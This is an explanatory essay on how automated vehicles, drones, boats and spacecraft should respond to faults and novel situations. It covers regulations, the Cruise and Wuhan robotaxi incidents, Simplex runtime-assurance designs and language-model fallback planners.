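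Smith therefore distinguishes an attainable condition, the best this driving system can do at the moment, from an expected one, the best a working driving system could do with the same vehicle on the same road. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driving system could get the car to the shoulder, so stopping in the lane, flashing the lights and calling for help is both attainable and expected. The same is true on a narrow road that a blizzard has made impassable. If the car instead hits a deer and loses critical sensors, it may be unable to tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, and stopping in the lane may be the best it can do. But the vehicle can still roll and steer, so a working driving system could reach the shoulder. The expected condition is therefore a stop on the shoulder, and the driving system has failed to achieve it, even if nobody is to blame.

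Under this proposal, a car should stop outside the active lanes unless the road or some part of the vehicle other than the driving system prevents it. Smith admits that the boundary between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. A brake actuator, for instance, could belong to either.

Novel situations do not fit J3016's two triggers well. When a road worker holds up a stop sign on a mapped street in fine weather, no part has failed and the car is inside its domain. J3016 also describes the minimal risk condition as one for a trip that "cannot or should not be continued". That is broad enough to include such a case, but the car has to detect the case itself.

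### From the first warning to standstill

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) specifies the whole manoeuvre for cars that keep their lane by themselves at up to 130 km/h, on roads with a barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. The driver must remain available, so the system is level 3 in SAE's terms. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties.

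The manoeuvre usually starts with a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take over. For a problem known in advance, such as the end of the permitted road, the system must issue the demand early enough that the car could still stop before getting there. It must issue the demand at once when it detects a failure or an "unplanned event", which the regulation defines as unknown in advance but very likely to happen. The regulation's examples are roadworks, bad weather, approaching emergency vehicles, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck. Manufacturers must declare the types of situation in which their system will hand over. For collision risks that the regulation does not spell out, the system must do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could.

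The car keeps driving while it waits for the driver. It may slow down but should not stop unless the situation requires it. The warning has to become more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still does nothing, the car may begin its "minimum risk manoeuvre" after 10 seconds at the earliest, or immediately after a severe failure. It brakes with its hazard lights on, aiming to decelerate at no more than 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but short of an emergency stop.

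A car that keeps going at 130 km/h covers 361 metres in those 10 seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres, so the car stops more than half a kilometre beyond the point where it signalled for help. At 60 km/h the total is about 200 metres. These distances are reasonable when the problem is a sleepy driver or a road that ends in two kilometres, but they are too long for an obstacle just ahead, for which the regulation has separate rules on emergency braking.

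The system also has to choose where to stop. Its options include an emergency lane, the hard shoulder, the ground beside the road, the slowest lane and the car's own lane, and it must pick the one that reduces risk the most in the circumstances. A car that can't change lanes by itself stops in its own lane, so the regulation limits such cars to 60 km/h. A car that does change lanes normally waits three seconds first and uses its indicator in place of the hazard lights. Once the car is stationary, the system switches itself off and leaves the hazard lights on. The car must not move again without manual input, which a driver can provide, but a robotaxi has to call its operator's staff.

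The UN has since written rules for cars with no driver, which its vehicle-regulation forum adopted on 24 June 2026 in parallel versions under two treaties. More than half of the 62 parties to the older treaty (1958) voted, and they agreed unanimously, according to an AFP report on CTV News. The version under that treaty, Regulation 185, is still formally a draft. United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties (at least 13) object. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives an expected start date about a month after its publication in July, but the six-month period runs to the end of January 2027.

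Regulation 185 replaces the minimal risk condition with a "mitigated risk condition", a name that no longer implies that the risk is as low as possible. Autocrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a supplier's summary of the rules, explains that a system that relies on a person as its fallback must move to this condition by itself if the person is missing or does not respond. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* states that the regulation sets out when a vehicle must reach the condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. Under the guidance, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. The possible outcomes it lists are stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot.

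So the new rules' general approach leaves Smith's question about the active lane unsettled. A Japanese delegate quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* explained that the rules depend less on tests with a pass mark than on a safety case, which is the manufacturer's own evidence and argument that the system is safe. A manufacturer whose cars stop in traffic will have to argue that this is acceptable, and an approval authority will have to decide whether it agrees.

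### When a stop is worth its cost

A simple rule can help with that argument. Suppose that driving on costs $G$ if the scene ahead is dangerous and nothing if it isn't, and that the chance of danger is $p$. Stopping costs $S$ in either case, through delay, blocked traffic and the risk that someone runs into the back of the car. Driving on then costs $pG$ on average, and the car should stop when

$$p>\frac{S}{G}.$$

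Suppose, for illustration, that stopping on a quiet street does 1 unit of harm and wrongly deciding to drive on does 1,000. The car should then stop if the chance of danger is above 0.1%. In a freeway lane, where a stationary car is itself a serious hazard, stopping might do 50 units of harm, which raises the threshold to 5%. The threshold is fifty times higher only because stopping does more harm there.

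The previous section described a detector for which only about 1 alarm in 100 was real. If every real alarm meant danger, the chance of danger after an alarm would be 1%. This is ten times the threshold for stopping on the quiet street but a fifth of the threshold on the freeway, so the car should stop only on the quiet street.

The vehicle could slow down instead. Suppose that slowing on the freeway causes 2 units of harm but halves the harm from a real danger, from 1000 units to 500. If $p$ is the probability that the danger is real, the average harm is $2+500p$ for slowing, $1000p$ for driving on and 50 for stopping. Slowing does the least harm on average when $p$ is between 0.4% and 9.6%, so the 1% alarm justifies it.

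The harm from a stop also depends on how many vehicles stop at once. Other drivers can steer around one stranded robotaxi, but a second one may block the way round. The stranded cars also have to share the same recovery staff. Suppose an operator has 10 people, each of whom can clear a car in 10 minutes. A single car waits 10 minutes. If 100 cars stop together, the staff clear them in ten rounds, so the last car waits 100 minutes and the average wait is 55. If $S$ is proportional to waiting time, its freeway value rises from 50 to 275 for each car, before counting the blocked detours.

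| Where the car stops | S | G | Stop if the chance of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet street | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Freeway lane, one car | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Freeway lane, 100 cars at once | 275 | 1,000 | 27.5% |

A car deciding alone would use the figure in the middle row, because it doesn't know what the other 99 are doing. The operator has to account for those other cars in advance, particularly when planning for events that affect the whole fleet at once, such as a network failure, a faulty software update or a power cut like the one that stalled Waymo's cars in San Francisco in December 2025.

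Engineers can estimate $S$ and $G$ before a trip and store them with the map, but the car has to estimate $p$ on the spot, in a scene it interprets poorly. On the quiet street a rough estimate is enough, since almost any serious doubt puts $p$ above 0.1%. On the freeway the decision may depend on whether $p$ is 2% or 10%, and the detectors in the previous section are not nearly that precise.

The rule also holds only if stopping removes all the danger. If stopping removes only a fraction $r$ of the expected harm, the threshold becomes $S/(rG)$. For a car on a flooding freeway, $r$ might be a tenth, and the threshold would be 50%. In the path of the Japanese tsunami, $r$ would be zero, and no value of $p$ could justify stopping.

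### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. According to Luu's notes on the investigation, it then started moving again with her stuck underneath and dragged her 20 feet (about 6 metres). She was seriously injured but survived.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Before the first collision, the robotaxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the car that hit her, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Carrier Management (2024) lists three later errors from Exponent's report: the robotaxi failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of its body had hit her, and got its own position wrong. It classified the crash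 as a side impact, for which its software was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane, but the situation required an emergency stop.

The robotaxi's fallback was to clear the lane, which is usually better than stopping in it, as Smith's proposal implies. It was the wrong choice here because the software had assessed the collision incorrectly. A car can stay where it is with very little information about its surroundings, but before pulling over it must detect whether the space around and beneath it is clear.

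The stopping rule also applies to moving off. Suppose that staying in the lane causes 50 units of harm and that moving with a person under the car causes 1,000. The car should stay put if the chance that someone is there exceeds 5%. This robotaxi had tracked a pedestrian until just before an impact and then could not locate her. Software that combined those two facts would surely have put the chance far above 5%. Waymo's car at the junction in May 2026 failed in a similar way when it stopped accounting for a police officer it could no longer detect.

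Cruise recalled the software on 7 November 2023. NHTSA quotes Cruise as describing a defect in which the collision-detection subsystem could make the car try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary". Regulation 157 addresses the same hazard by banning a vehicle from moving off without manual input after a minimum risk manoeuvre, though it does not apply in California. Such a ban would have prevented the dragging if the car's first stop counted as the end of its manoeuvre.

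Cruise's conduct after the crash damaged the company further. Cruise reports that California's DMV suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it had not disclosed, at a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had pulled forward and dragged the woman. Cruise then hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to review its dealings with regulators. The firm found that staff had played, or tried to play, a video showing the dragging but had not mentioned the dragging aloud, and that transmission problems had kept regulators from seeing that part. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* also quotes the firm's conclusion that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. Smith (2024) points out that Cruise and General Motors were both clients of Quinn Emanuel, and that the firm's report leaves out General Motors'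 internal discussions.

Cruise's chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

### The Wuhan stoppage

Late on 31 March 2026, police in the Chinese city of Wuhan began receiving reports of robotaxis stopped in the middle of the road. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu. The next day, the police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and said the cause was still under investigation. They said that passengers had got out safely and nobody was hurt. A traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more in a video published by the news outlet The Paper, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The doors worked, but the officer said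 some passengers had been afraid to step out into heavy traffic and had called the police.

凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article by the technology desk of the Chinese news portal Phoenix a hundred days after the event, offers a more specific explanation. It states that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a minimal-risk strategy that made them stop where they were. It reports that 80 to 100 cars stopped on main roads, including the second and third ring roads, and that there were several rear-end crashes by drivers who could not swerve in time. The article gives no source for its claim about the lost connection.

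A passenger's account offers some support. He told Red Star News that his car turned a corner and stopped, and that the screen displayed a request to keep his seat belt on because staff would arrive in about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, he pressed the emergency button. An agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and offered a refund. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a report on the service's later return, repeats his story. Other passengers fared worse, including one in Phoenix's article who spent nearly two hours on an elevated road and got no real help from the emergency button or the telephone on the rear screen. The traffic police eventually had to rescue the stranded passengers.

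Baidu suspended the service across Wuhan the next day and began accepting bookings again in some outlying districts in August. By 5 September it had not disclosed the root cause or what it had changed. In August it also updated the risk notice in its app, which now lists network faults, communication breakdowns, hacking and power failures as known risks that users accept by ordering a ride.

If the press explanation is right, the design was poor. Losing contact with the cloud gives a car no new information about the road ahead, so it hardly changes the chance that driving another few hundred metres is dangerous. But the car can no longer get remote help if it later fails to interpret its surroundings, so it should end the trip soon, in a sensible place. A working car should not halt in a lane of a ring road for this reason, especially at the same moment as dozens of others. By Smith's standard,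 any car that could have reached a side street or a shoulder failed to reach its expected minimal risk condition.

But "system failure" could also mean that the driving software stopped working. In that case, an immediate stop may have been the best response available, and the fault would be the lack of a backup. An industry insider told The Paper that something unexpected had probably triggered a safety self-check in the cars, and defended such stops as a deliberate way to keep people safe. Outsiders cannot tell which of these accounts is correct until Baidu or the city publishes the cause.

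### What regulators now expect

China was already writing a mandatory national standard for automated driving when the cars stopped. The industry ministry had published a draft for comment in February 2026, and the drafters finished the version for final approval on 16 June. According to 凤凰网科技, this version requires that when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the automated system must carry out a reasonable control strategy using its own on-board resources and may not leave the problem to remote staff.

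The requirement addresses the dependence on a network, but its effect depends largely on how regulators interpret "reasonable". If the press account is correct, the cars in Wuhan handled the loss of contact locally, by stopping. A regulator that accepts stopping in the lane as reasonable would let the same thing happen again. The standard would change the outcome if regulators read it as requiring cars to get out of traffic before they stop.

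In the United States, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless vehicles on 8 July about how the vehicles behave around police, firefighters and ambulances. Some vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and fire crews, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called the inability to detect and respond to such scenes a "functional insufficiency", a term used in ISO 21448. He wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'".

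Morrison's point limits how far developers can rely on the heavy-tail argument. They can reasonably say they could not have foreseen every strange event, but fires and crashes happen in every city every day. Developers whose fleets meet them regularly have no excuse for treating each one as unforeseen. The details of a fire may be new, but general rules such as keeping clear of flashing lights would still cover most fires.

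The letter names no companies or incidents and gives no counts, so it does not show how often driverless vehicles get in the way compared with human drivers. NHTSA asked the developers to meet with it by the end of July and present their solutions. According to its accompanying press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, it has also begun work on performance standards for automated vehicles. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, wants those standards to cover exceptional situations. Manufacturers would have to identify conditions in which ordinary driving rules conflict with emergency directions or people's safety, and demonstrate what the vehicle does in each one and when its confidence drops.

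### Whether stopping should remain the default

The main argument for stopping is that a car can do it with little understanding of the situation. Braking also quickly reduces the harm the car can do, because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed. A car that slows from 60 to 30 km/h loses three quarters of its kinetic energy. Once the car is stationary, misreading its surroundings can no longer cause it to drive into anyone, and people have time to find out what is wrong. Most other road users know how to respond to a stationary car with its hazard lights on. Engineers can also test braking far more thoroughly than a manoeuvre that depends on interpreting the scene.

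Both incidents lend this argument some support. In San Francisco, Cruise's software added to the harm by moving the car after it had stopped. In Wuhan, about a hundred cars stopped on busy roads at night, and the police reported no injuries. The lack of injuries may have been partly luck, since rear-end crashes were reported, but the result could have been much worse if the cars had kept driving with a serious fault.

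The case against stopping is that it moves risk from the car to other people, such as a driver who comes up fast behind a stationary robotaxi or a patient waiting for an ambulance that can't get past. The vehicle's operator bears much less of this risk, so it is likely to underestimate $S$. If it counts only a tenth of the freeway value of $S$, 5 units instead of 50, its cars will stop whenever the chance of danger exceeds 0.5%, when 5% would be the right threshold for everyone together. Needless stops also annoy passengers and cost the operator fares, which gives it a reason to stop less often, but passengers are only some of the people affected.

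Public statistics do little to correct this. Crash counts leave out a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine without touching it, as Tsipursky notes. The new UN rules require manufacturers to report when a vehicle fails to reach a mitigated risk condition that it needs. In an April 2026 comment recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE observed that the text doesn't require a report when the vehicle reaches the condition in an unsafe place, and doesn't define an unsafe place to stop. Under this reporting requirement, a manufacturer whose cars halted across a ring road could count every stop as a success. If regulators collected data on the place and duration of every stop, and on any emergency vehicle it delayed, they could at least estimate $S$ themselves.

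Stopping is still the best default for a car on an ordinary street, since $S$ is low there and almost every alternative requires the car to understand more of the situation. Elsewhere, operators have to prepare for the stop. They can choose routes that have shoulders or side streets at short intervals, keep cars out of tunnels and off bridges when the network is unreliable, and avoid any fault response that halts the whole fleet at once. A freeway car also needs a way to reach the shoulder after its main driving system has failed. Braking from 130 km/h at the rate in Regulation 157 takes 9 seconds, during which another onboard system has to sense the road, steer and brake.

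## Backup controllers, and machines that cannot simply stop

When a car fails on the freeway, the second system that brings it to the shoulder has to take control while the car can still get there. A standard design for this kind of handover is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Most of the time, the machine is run by an advanced controller that performs well but is too complex to verify. A backup controller performs less well, but engineers have verified that it keeps the machine safe. A monitor checks the machine's state many times a second and gives control to the backup before it is too late for the backup to help. Crenshaw's doctoral thesis (2008), which Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a general way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

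*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting a list. Bubble sort is slow, but programmers can prove it correct. Suppose there is also a much faster program that nobody can verify. A small verified checker lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add or delete items, then goes through the result once to check that it is in order. If the fast program gets the order wrong or takes too long, bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct.

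A command to a physical machine is harder to check, because often nobody can say whether a particular steering angle is correct. Sha's monitor therefore only checks whether the backup could still stabilise the machine after the command, and allows the command if it could. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated normal flight software and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

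A Simplex monitor doesn't have to detect that a situation is unfamiliar. If a neural network mistakes a picture of a stop sign for a real one, the monitor can ignore the cause and check only where the machine is heading. This avoids much of the trouble with anomaly scores, but the design requires that faults in the advanced software cannot corrupt the backup and that the backup always runs on time. The backup must also work correctly under every fault in the "fault model", the designers' list of what could go wrong, which may not include a novel situation.

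### The recoverable set

The monitor must be able to identify the states from which the backup can still save the machine. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all the safety constraints. The recoverable set contains the admissible states from which the backup can keep the machine inside that set from then on. A car heading straight for a wall at 100 km/h from two metres away is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash, so the state is outside the recoverable set.

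If the backup controller simply brakes in a straight line, the set follows from school physics. Let $t$ be the reaction time, $a$ the deceleration and $d$ the distance the car can see to be clear. The greatest safe speed $v$ satisfies

$$vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}=d,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v=a\left(\sqrt{t^2+\frac{2d}{a}}-t\right).$$

A car that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s² can safely travel at up to 15 m/s (54 km/h) with 30 metres of clear road ahead. At that speed, it covers 7.5 metres before the brakes act and 22.5 metres while braking.

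The monitor has to switch somewhat earlier than this because the car keeps moving between checks. Suppose it checks every 0.1 seconds, and the advanced controller can accelerate at 3 m/s². By the next check, the car could have moved 1.5 metres and reached 15.3 m/s, a speed from which it needs 31.1 metres to stop. The monitor should therefore switch when 32.6 metres are left. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes this as a common technique, which shrinks the recoverable set by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and how long a time step lasts.

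Most machines have too many variables for such a simple formula. Reachability analysis starts from the forbidden states and works backwards to find every state from which the machine might be unable to avoid them. One version, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, allows for the worst disturbance within stated limits. The calculation usually runs on a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. A drone's position, orientation and their rates of change make twelve variables.

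A control barrier function avoids the grid. Engineers look for a function $h$ of the machine's state that is positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge. They then allow only commands that satisfy

$$\dot h\ge-\gamma h .$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The closer the machine gets to the edge, the more slowly it may approach. If $h$ starts at $h_0$, then after $s$ seconds it is still at least $h_0e^{-\gamma s}$, so it never reaches zero.

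For the braking car, $h$ can be the spare distance, $d-vt-v^2/(2a)$. A car at a steady 15 m/s uses up 15 metres of spare distance each second. If $\gamma$ is 1 per second, the car may hold that speed only while it has at least 15 metres to spare, or 45 metres of clear road. Then it has to start slowing down. The barrier function restrains the advanced controller gradually, whereas a plain Simplex monitor does nothing until the margin runs out and then takes over completely.

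Other designs do more of the calculation while the machine is running. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, describes one by Musau and colleagues that adds a short-term reachability check to a learned controller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes others that extend the recoverable region when the predicted next state falls outside it.

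Engineers disagree about how much they must verify in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that requires extensive verification of the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic, and another that makes no assumptions about the backup. Extensive verification suits a backup that performs a fixed manoeuvre, such as the one in Auto GCAS, which rolls a fighter aircraft and pulls up to keep it from hitting the ground.

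Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues take the second approach in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021). Their monitor treats both controllers as black boxes and checks the backup's planned commands before the machine needs them. If the newest plan fails the check, the machine follows the last plan that passed. They prove that the architecture is safe and apply it to groups of simulated F-16s, which avoid collisions even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes issue unsafe commands. Engineers can then use a powerful backup that nobody could verify in advance, but the runtime check still depends on correctly predicting how the aircraft will move.

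### When to switch back

A monitor that restored normal control as soon as the machine re-entered the recoverable set might soon have to switch again. Rapid switching is itself dangerous, because two controllers that are each stable alone can make a machine unstable when they alternate. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore requires the backup to stabilise the machine before the advanced controller returns. It uses a dwell time, a minimum period under the backup long enough for the effects of the switch to die down.

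Engineers can also set a wider margin for switching back to the advanced controller than for switching to the backup. If the braking car's backup takes control at 32.6 metres, the monitor might wait for 45 metres of clear road before switching back.

Neither condition is enough in a novel situation. A car that has stopped in front of thick smoke is stable, and its sensors may detect plenty of clear road in the wrong direction. A monitor that checks only speed and distance would let it drive on while the smoke is still there. The system also needs confirmation that the cause of the stop has gone, such as a sensor check, a new assessment of the scene or a person's approval. The Cruise robotaxi had stopped before it moved off again with a pedestrian underneath, and a stability test would have approved that move.

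### Wrong about the grip or the clear distance

The recoverable set is only as accurate as the numbers that define it. In the braking case, the deceleration $a$ depends on the road's grip, and the clear distance $d$ depends on what the software classifies as clear. Either can be wrong in a situation the designers did not foresee. The table shows what happens to a car travelling at 15 m/s when its software assumes good grip and 30 metres of clear road.

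| Actual conditions | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching the obstacle | Greatest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 30 m | 0 | 15 m/s |
| Slippery road, deceleration 2 m/s² | 64 m | 11.6 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Obstacle at 20 m that the software misses | 30 m | 10 m/s | 11.9 m/s |
| Both | 64 m | 13.2 m/s | 8 m/s |

In every row, the monitor's proof that the car can stop is logically valid but rests on a false premise. On the slippery road, the backup brakes as designed, and the car still hits the obstacle at 42 km/h.

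A car that always assumed a deceleration of 2 m/s² would be safe on the slippery road, but it would also drive at 10 m/s on dry roads where 15 m/s would be safe. A car can estimate grip by braking gently, provided that the road ahead is like the road underneath it. No similar margin covers failing to recognise an obstacle, because software that misses floodwater or a cable may report the whole road as clear. Even a simple backup controller can make the same mistake, since both controllers often rely on the same picture of the surroundings.

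Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, make the same criticism of reachability analysis and barrier functions in general. Both need a precise model of the environment and an explicit definition of failure, which are not always available in open environments.

### Keeping several fallbacks within reach

A language model may be able to recognise a danger that nobody defined in advance, but it takes time to answer, and a moving machine can lose its options while it waits. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* presents AESOP, a system that deals with this delay. Its fast detector compares each scene with past ones, running 20 times a second on a small onboard computer. When the detector flags an anomaly, a slower language model judges whether it matters and, if it does, chooses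 a fallback from a list.

A planner keeps those fallbacks possible in the meantime. For a delivery drone, they might be landing in a car park or in a field. The planner continually works out routes to the customer and to each landing site. After an alarm, it requires the routes to the landing sites to be identical for as long as the language model may need to choose. The drone flies this shared stretch while it waits, generally slowing down to keep both sites within reach. Engineers supply the landing regions and an upper limit on the language model's thinking time. The paper proves that the drone will reach whichever site the language model chooses, provided that the language model answers within the limit and the drone moves as its motion model predicts.

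In 500 simulated scenarios, AESOP reached the chosen site every time. An earlier planner that ignored the delay did so in 23% of them, and one that started planning only after the danger was clear did so in 15%. This is strong evidence that planners must allow for thinking time. A scenario counted as a success if the drone reached the region that the language model had picked, so the results do not show whether that region was the right choice.

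A separate test used written descriptions of air-taxi scenes to measure how well language models judge whether an anomaly calls for a fallback. GPT-4, when it reasoned step by step, called for one in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. At that rate, the drone would have flown on through about one danger in nine, even with several good landing plans available. Llama 2, a much smaller model, did little better than chance.

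The models also took longer to reply in practice than the 1.5 seconds allowed in the simulation. In tests with the drone's onboard computer, GPT-4 took an average of 19 seconds to reply over the network, and the older GPT-3.5 took 3 seconds. At its average speed of 2.5 m/s, the simulated drone would fly 47 metres in 19 seconds. The team used GPT-3.5 on a real drone, which had to land on a red box. The system was set up to land normally if the only surprise was a keyboard on the ground, to divert to a blue box if another drone had already landed on the red one, and to divert to a holding zone if both boxes were taken. The paper does not specify what the machine should do if the model misses its deadline.

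Ganai and colleagues, several of whom had worked on AESOP, designed FORTRESS to do most of its reasoning before an alarm. During normal flight, it periodically uses a vision-language model to identify possible landing places, which takes about 6 seconds. Another model lists ways things could go wrong nearby, such as high temperatures or injury to a worker. After an alarm, the drone compares what it sees with that list in about a hundredth of a second and plans a route in 1.3 seconds. FORTRESS can find new landing places, whereas AESOP relies on regions that engineers defined beforehand.

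FORTRESS found a safe landing plan more than 90% of the time in a simulated city where some roofs had people, vehicles or fire engines on them, and in the other cases every roof was occupied. A walking robot on a building site treated a person or a ladder alone as safe but a person on a ladder as a hazard, though its records contained no such accident. The accuracy of these judgements depended on which text model compared the descriptions. The best model for synthetic boat scenes scored 97%, averaged over safe and unsafe descriptions, but 73% on the real robot's data, where a different model scored 90%. Developers who chose a model from synthetic tests could easily have picked the wrong one.

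FORTRESS improves the estimate of what is clear, but it still assumes engineers know how the machine moves. Ganai and colleagues list varying surface friction and wind among the conditions it does not yet handle. In the braking example, a language model might recognise the floodwater and correct $d$, but an error in $a$ would go unnoticed.

Draft rules from the International Maritime Organization would require autonomous ships to detect that they have left their operational design domain, enter a predefined fallback state and notify the operator, who must be able to take over at any moment. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) adapts AESOP's approach to a small unmanned boat. The boat's model receives a camera image with short numbered paths drawn over the water and picks one, or holds the boat in place, until a person takes control.

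The team tested it on 40 harbour scenes with a fire, a person in the water, a diver's flag or an unusual sign. At least eleven people rated the options in each scene, and an option counted as acceptable if 60% of them accepted it. The best model chose an acceptable option in 68% of the scenes. Always turning to starboard was acceptable in 50%, and always staying put in 45%. With only 40 scenes, the margins of error overlap, so the size of the model's advantage is uncertain. The models were better at describing a scene than at choosing a path through it, and they often missed small cues such as the diver's flag.

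The whole chain worked in five runs on the water, although a person raised the alert by hand and the model took about 30 seconds to respond. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments on automated river vessels that suggest a person needs more than 20 seconds to take over, so a person could be in control before this model responded. A faster model responded in about 7 seconds and made an acceptable choice in 60% of the scenes.

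### When standing still is no refuge

A boat can stay put, but doing so failed the raters' test in more than half of the harbour scenes. Many other machines cannot stop at all, or can stop only for a while, so their designers need another fallback.

Many drones that lose their radio link climb to a preset height, fly back to the recorded take-off point and land, rather than hover and drain the battery. This requires a working position estimate, a clear route at the chosen height and enough charge. Suppose a drone flies at 15 m/s through the air and has 20 minutes of charge. In still air it can fly outwards for 10 minutes before it must turn back. With a tailwind of 10 m/s it flies out at 25 m/s but returns at 5 m/s, so the way back takes five times as long, and it must turn after 3 minutes and 20 seconds. A drone that does not account for the wind could leave its recoverable set without any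 sign of trouble. A drone that took off from a moving boat might return to the recorded point and land in open water.

An underwater vehicle can stop its motors as part of a safe response. Designers usually make it slightly lighter than the water it displaces, so it then drifts upwards, and many vehicles can drop a weight to rise faster. At the surface it can use satellite navigation and radio, which do not work at depth. The ascent requires almost no understanding of the situation, so it is a better fallback than the drone's return flight. Under an ice shelf, however, the vehicle would end up pressed against the ice and out of contact, so it has to find its way back to open water, which is as demanding as the drone's return.

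A spacecraft cannot stop moving, but between planets there is usually nothing for it to hit. When its software detects a serious fault, the spacecraft enters safe mode. It shuts down nonessential equipment, turns its solar panels towards the Sun if it has any, points an antenna at Earth and waits for instructions. It can usually stay in this mode for days or weeks, so safe mode is a true safe state for most of a mission.

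NASA's New Horizons entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before its flyby of Pluto. Its main computer had overloaded while compressing pictures and storing the flyby commands at the same time. The spacecraft switched to its backup computer and contacted Earth after more than an hour of silence. Radio signals took about four and a half hours each way, so the engineers had to wait about nine hours for an answer to each question. They restored normal science operations on 7 July, in time for the flyby.

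The same response during the flyby would have ruined it. At about 14 kilometres a second, New Horizons travelled some 450,000 kilometres in nine hours, and it could not go back for a second attempt. Its operators therefore changed the fault response for the encounter, so that the spacecraft would try to fix a problem itself and rejoin the planned sequence without waiting for Earth.

Missions override safe mode for critical manoeuvres for the same reason. When the Cassini spacecraft reached Saturn in 2004, it had to fire its engine for about 96 minutes to enter orbit, and a signal to Earth took 84 minutes. If the engine had stopped early and stayed off, Cassini would have flown past the planet. McGhan, Murray and colleagues note in *A Risk-Aware Architecture for Resilient Spacecraft Operations* that Cassini's onboard software calculated changes in the spacecraft's energy so that the manoeuvre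 could succeed even if the system rebooted or something failed partway through.

The rule for cars, to stop only when the chance of danger exceeds $S/G$, gives the same answer. The loss from stopping, $S$, is a few days of science during a quiet cruise, but the whole mission during orbit insertion. Carrying on could lose no more than that, so $S/G$ is then 1. Since the chance of danger cannot exceed 1, the rule never justifies stopping during orbit insertion, however great the doubt.

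### The case for working through a fault

Engineers can plan an override for a manoeuvre they know is coming. The Resilient Spacecraft Executive, a design from the California Institute of Technology, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and other institutions, would extend the principle to the whole mission. The study behind it, *Engineering Resilient Space Systems* (Murray, Day and colleagues, 2013), gives the main reason, which is that a system has to adapt faster than the effects of a problem spread. If a fault on a Venus lander will destroy an instrument within an hour, the lander cannot wait for a team on Earth to diagnose it.

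McGhan and colleagues write that current spacecraft rely on hundreds of preprogrammed reflexes, while people on the ground do most of the reasoning. Their design is meant to let a spacecraft "fly through most anomalies" and enter safe mode only when it probably can't achieve its goals without help. A state estimator works out the condition of the spacecraft and its surroundings. Existing flight software supplies the reflexes at the lowest level. A middle layer runs behaviours that engineers have validated in advance, and the top layer makes new plans when circumstances change.

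The top layer treats risk as a budget that mission control sets. Suppose a rover may take a total risk of 2% to visit two rocks near a crater's rim, and scientists value one rock far more than the other. The rover might keep its distance from the less valuable rock, at a risk of 0.5%, and drive closer to the other, at a risk of 1.5%. This calculation needs a probability for each hazard, but there is no past data for estimating the probability of a new one.

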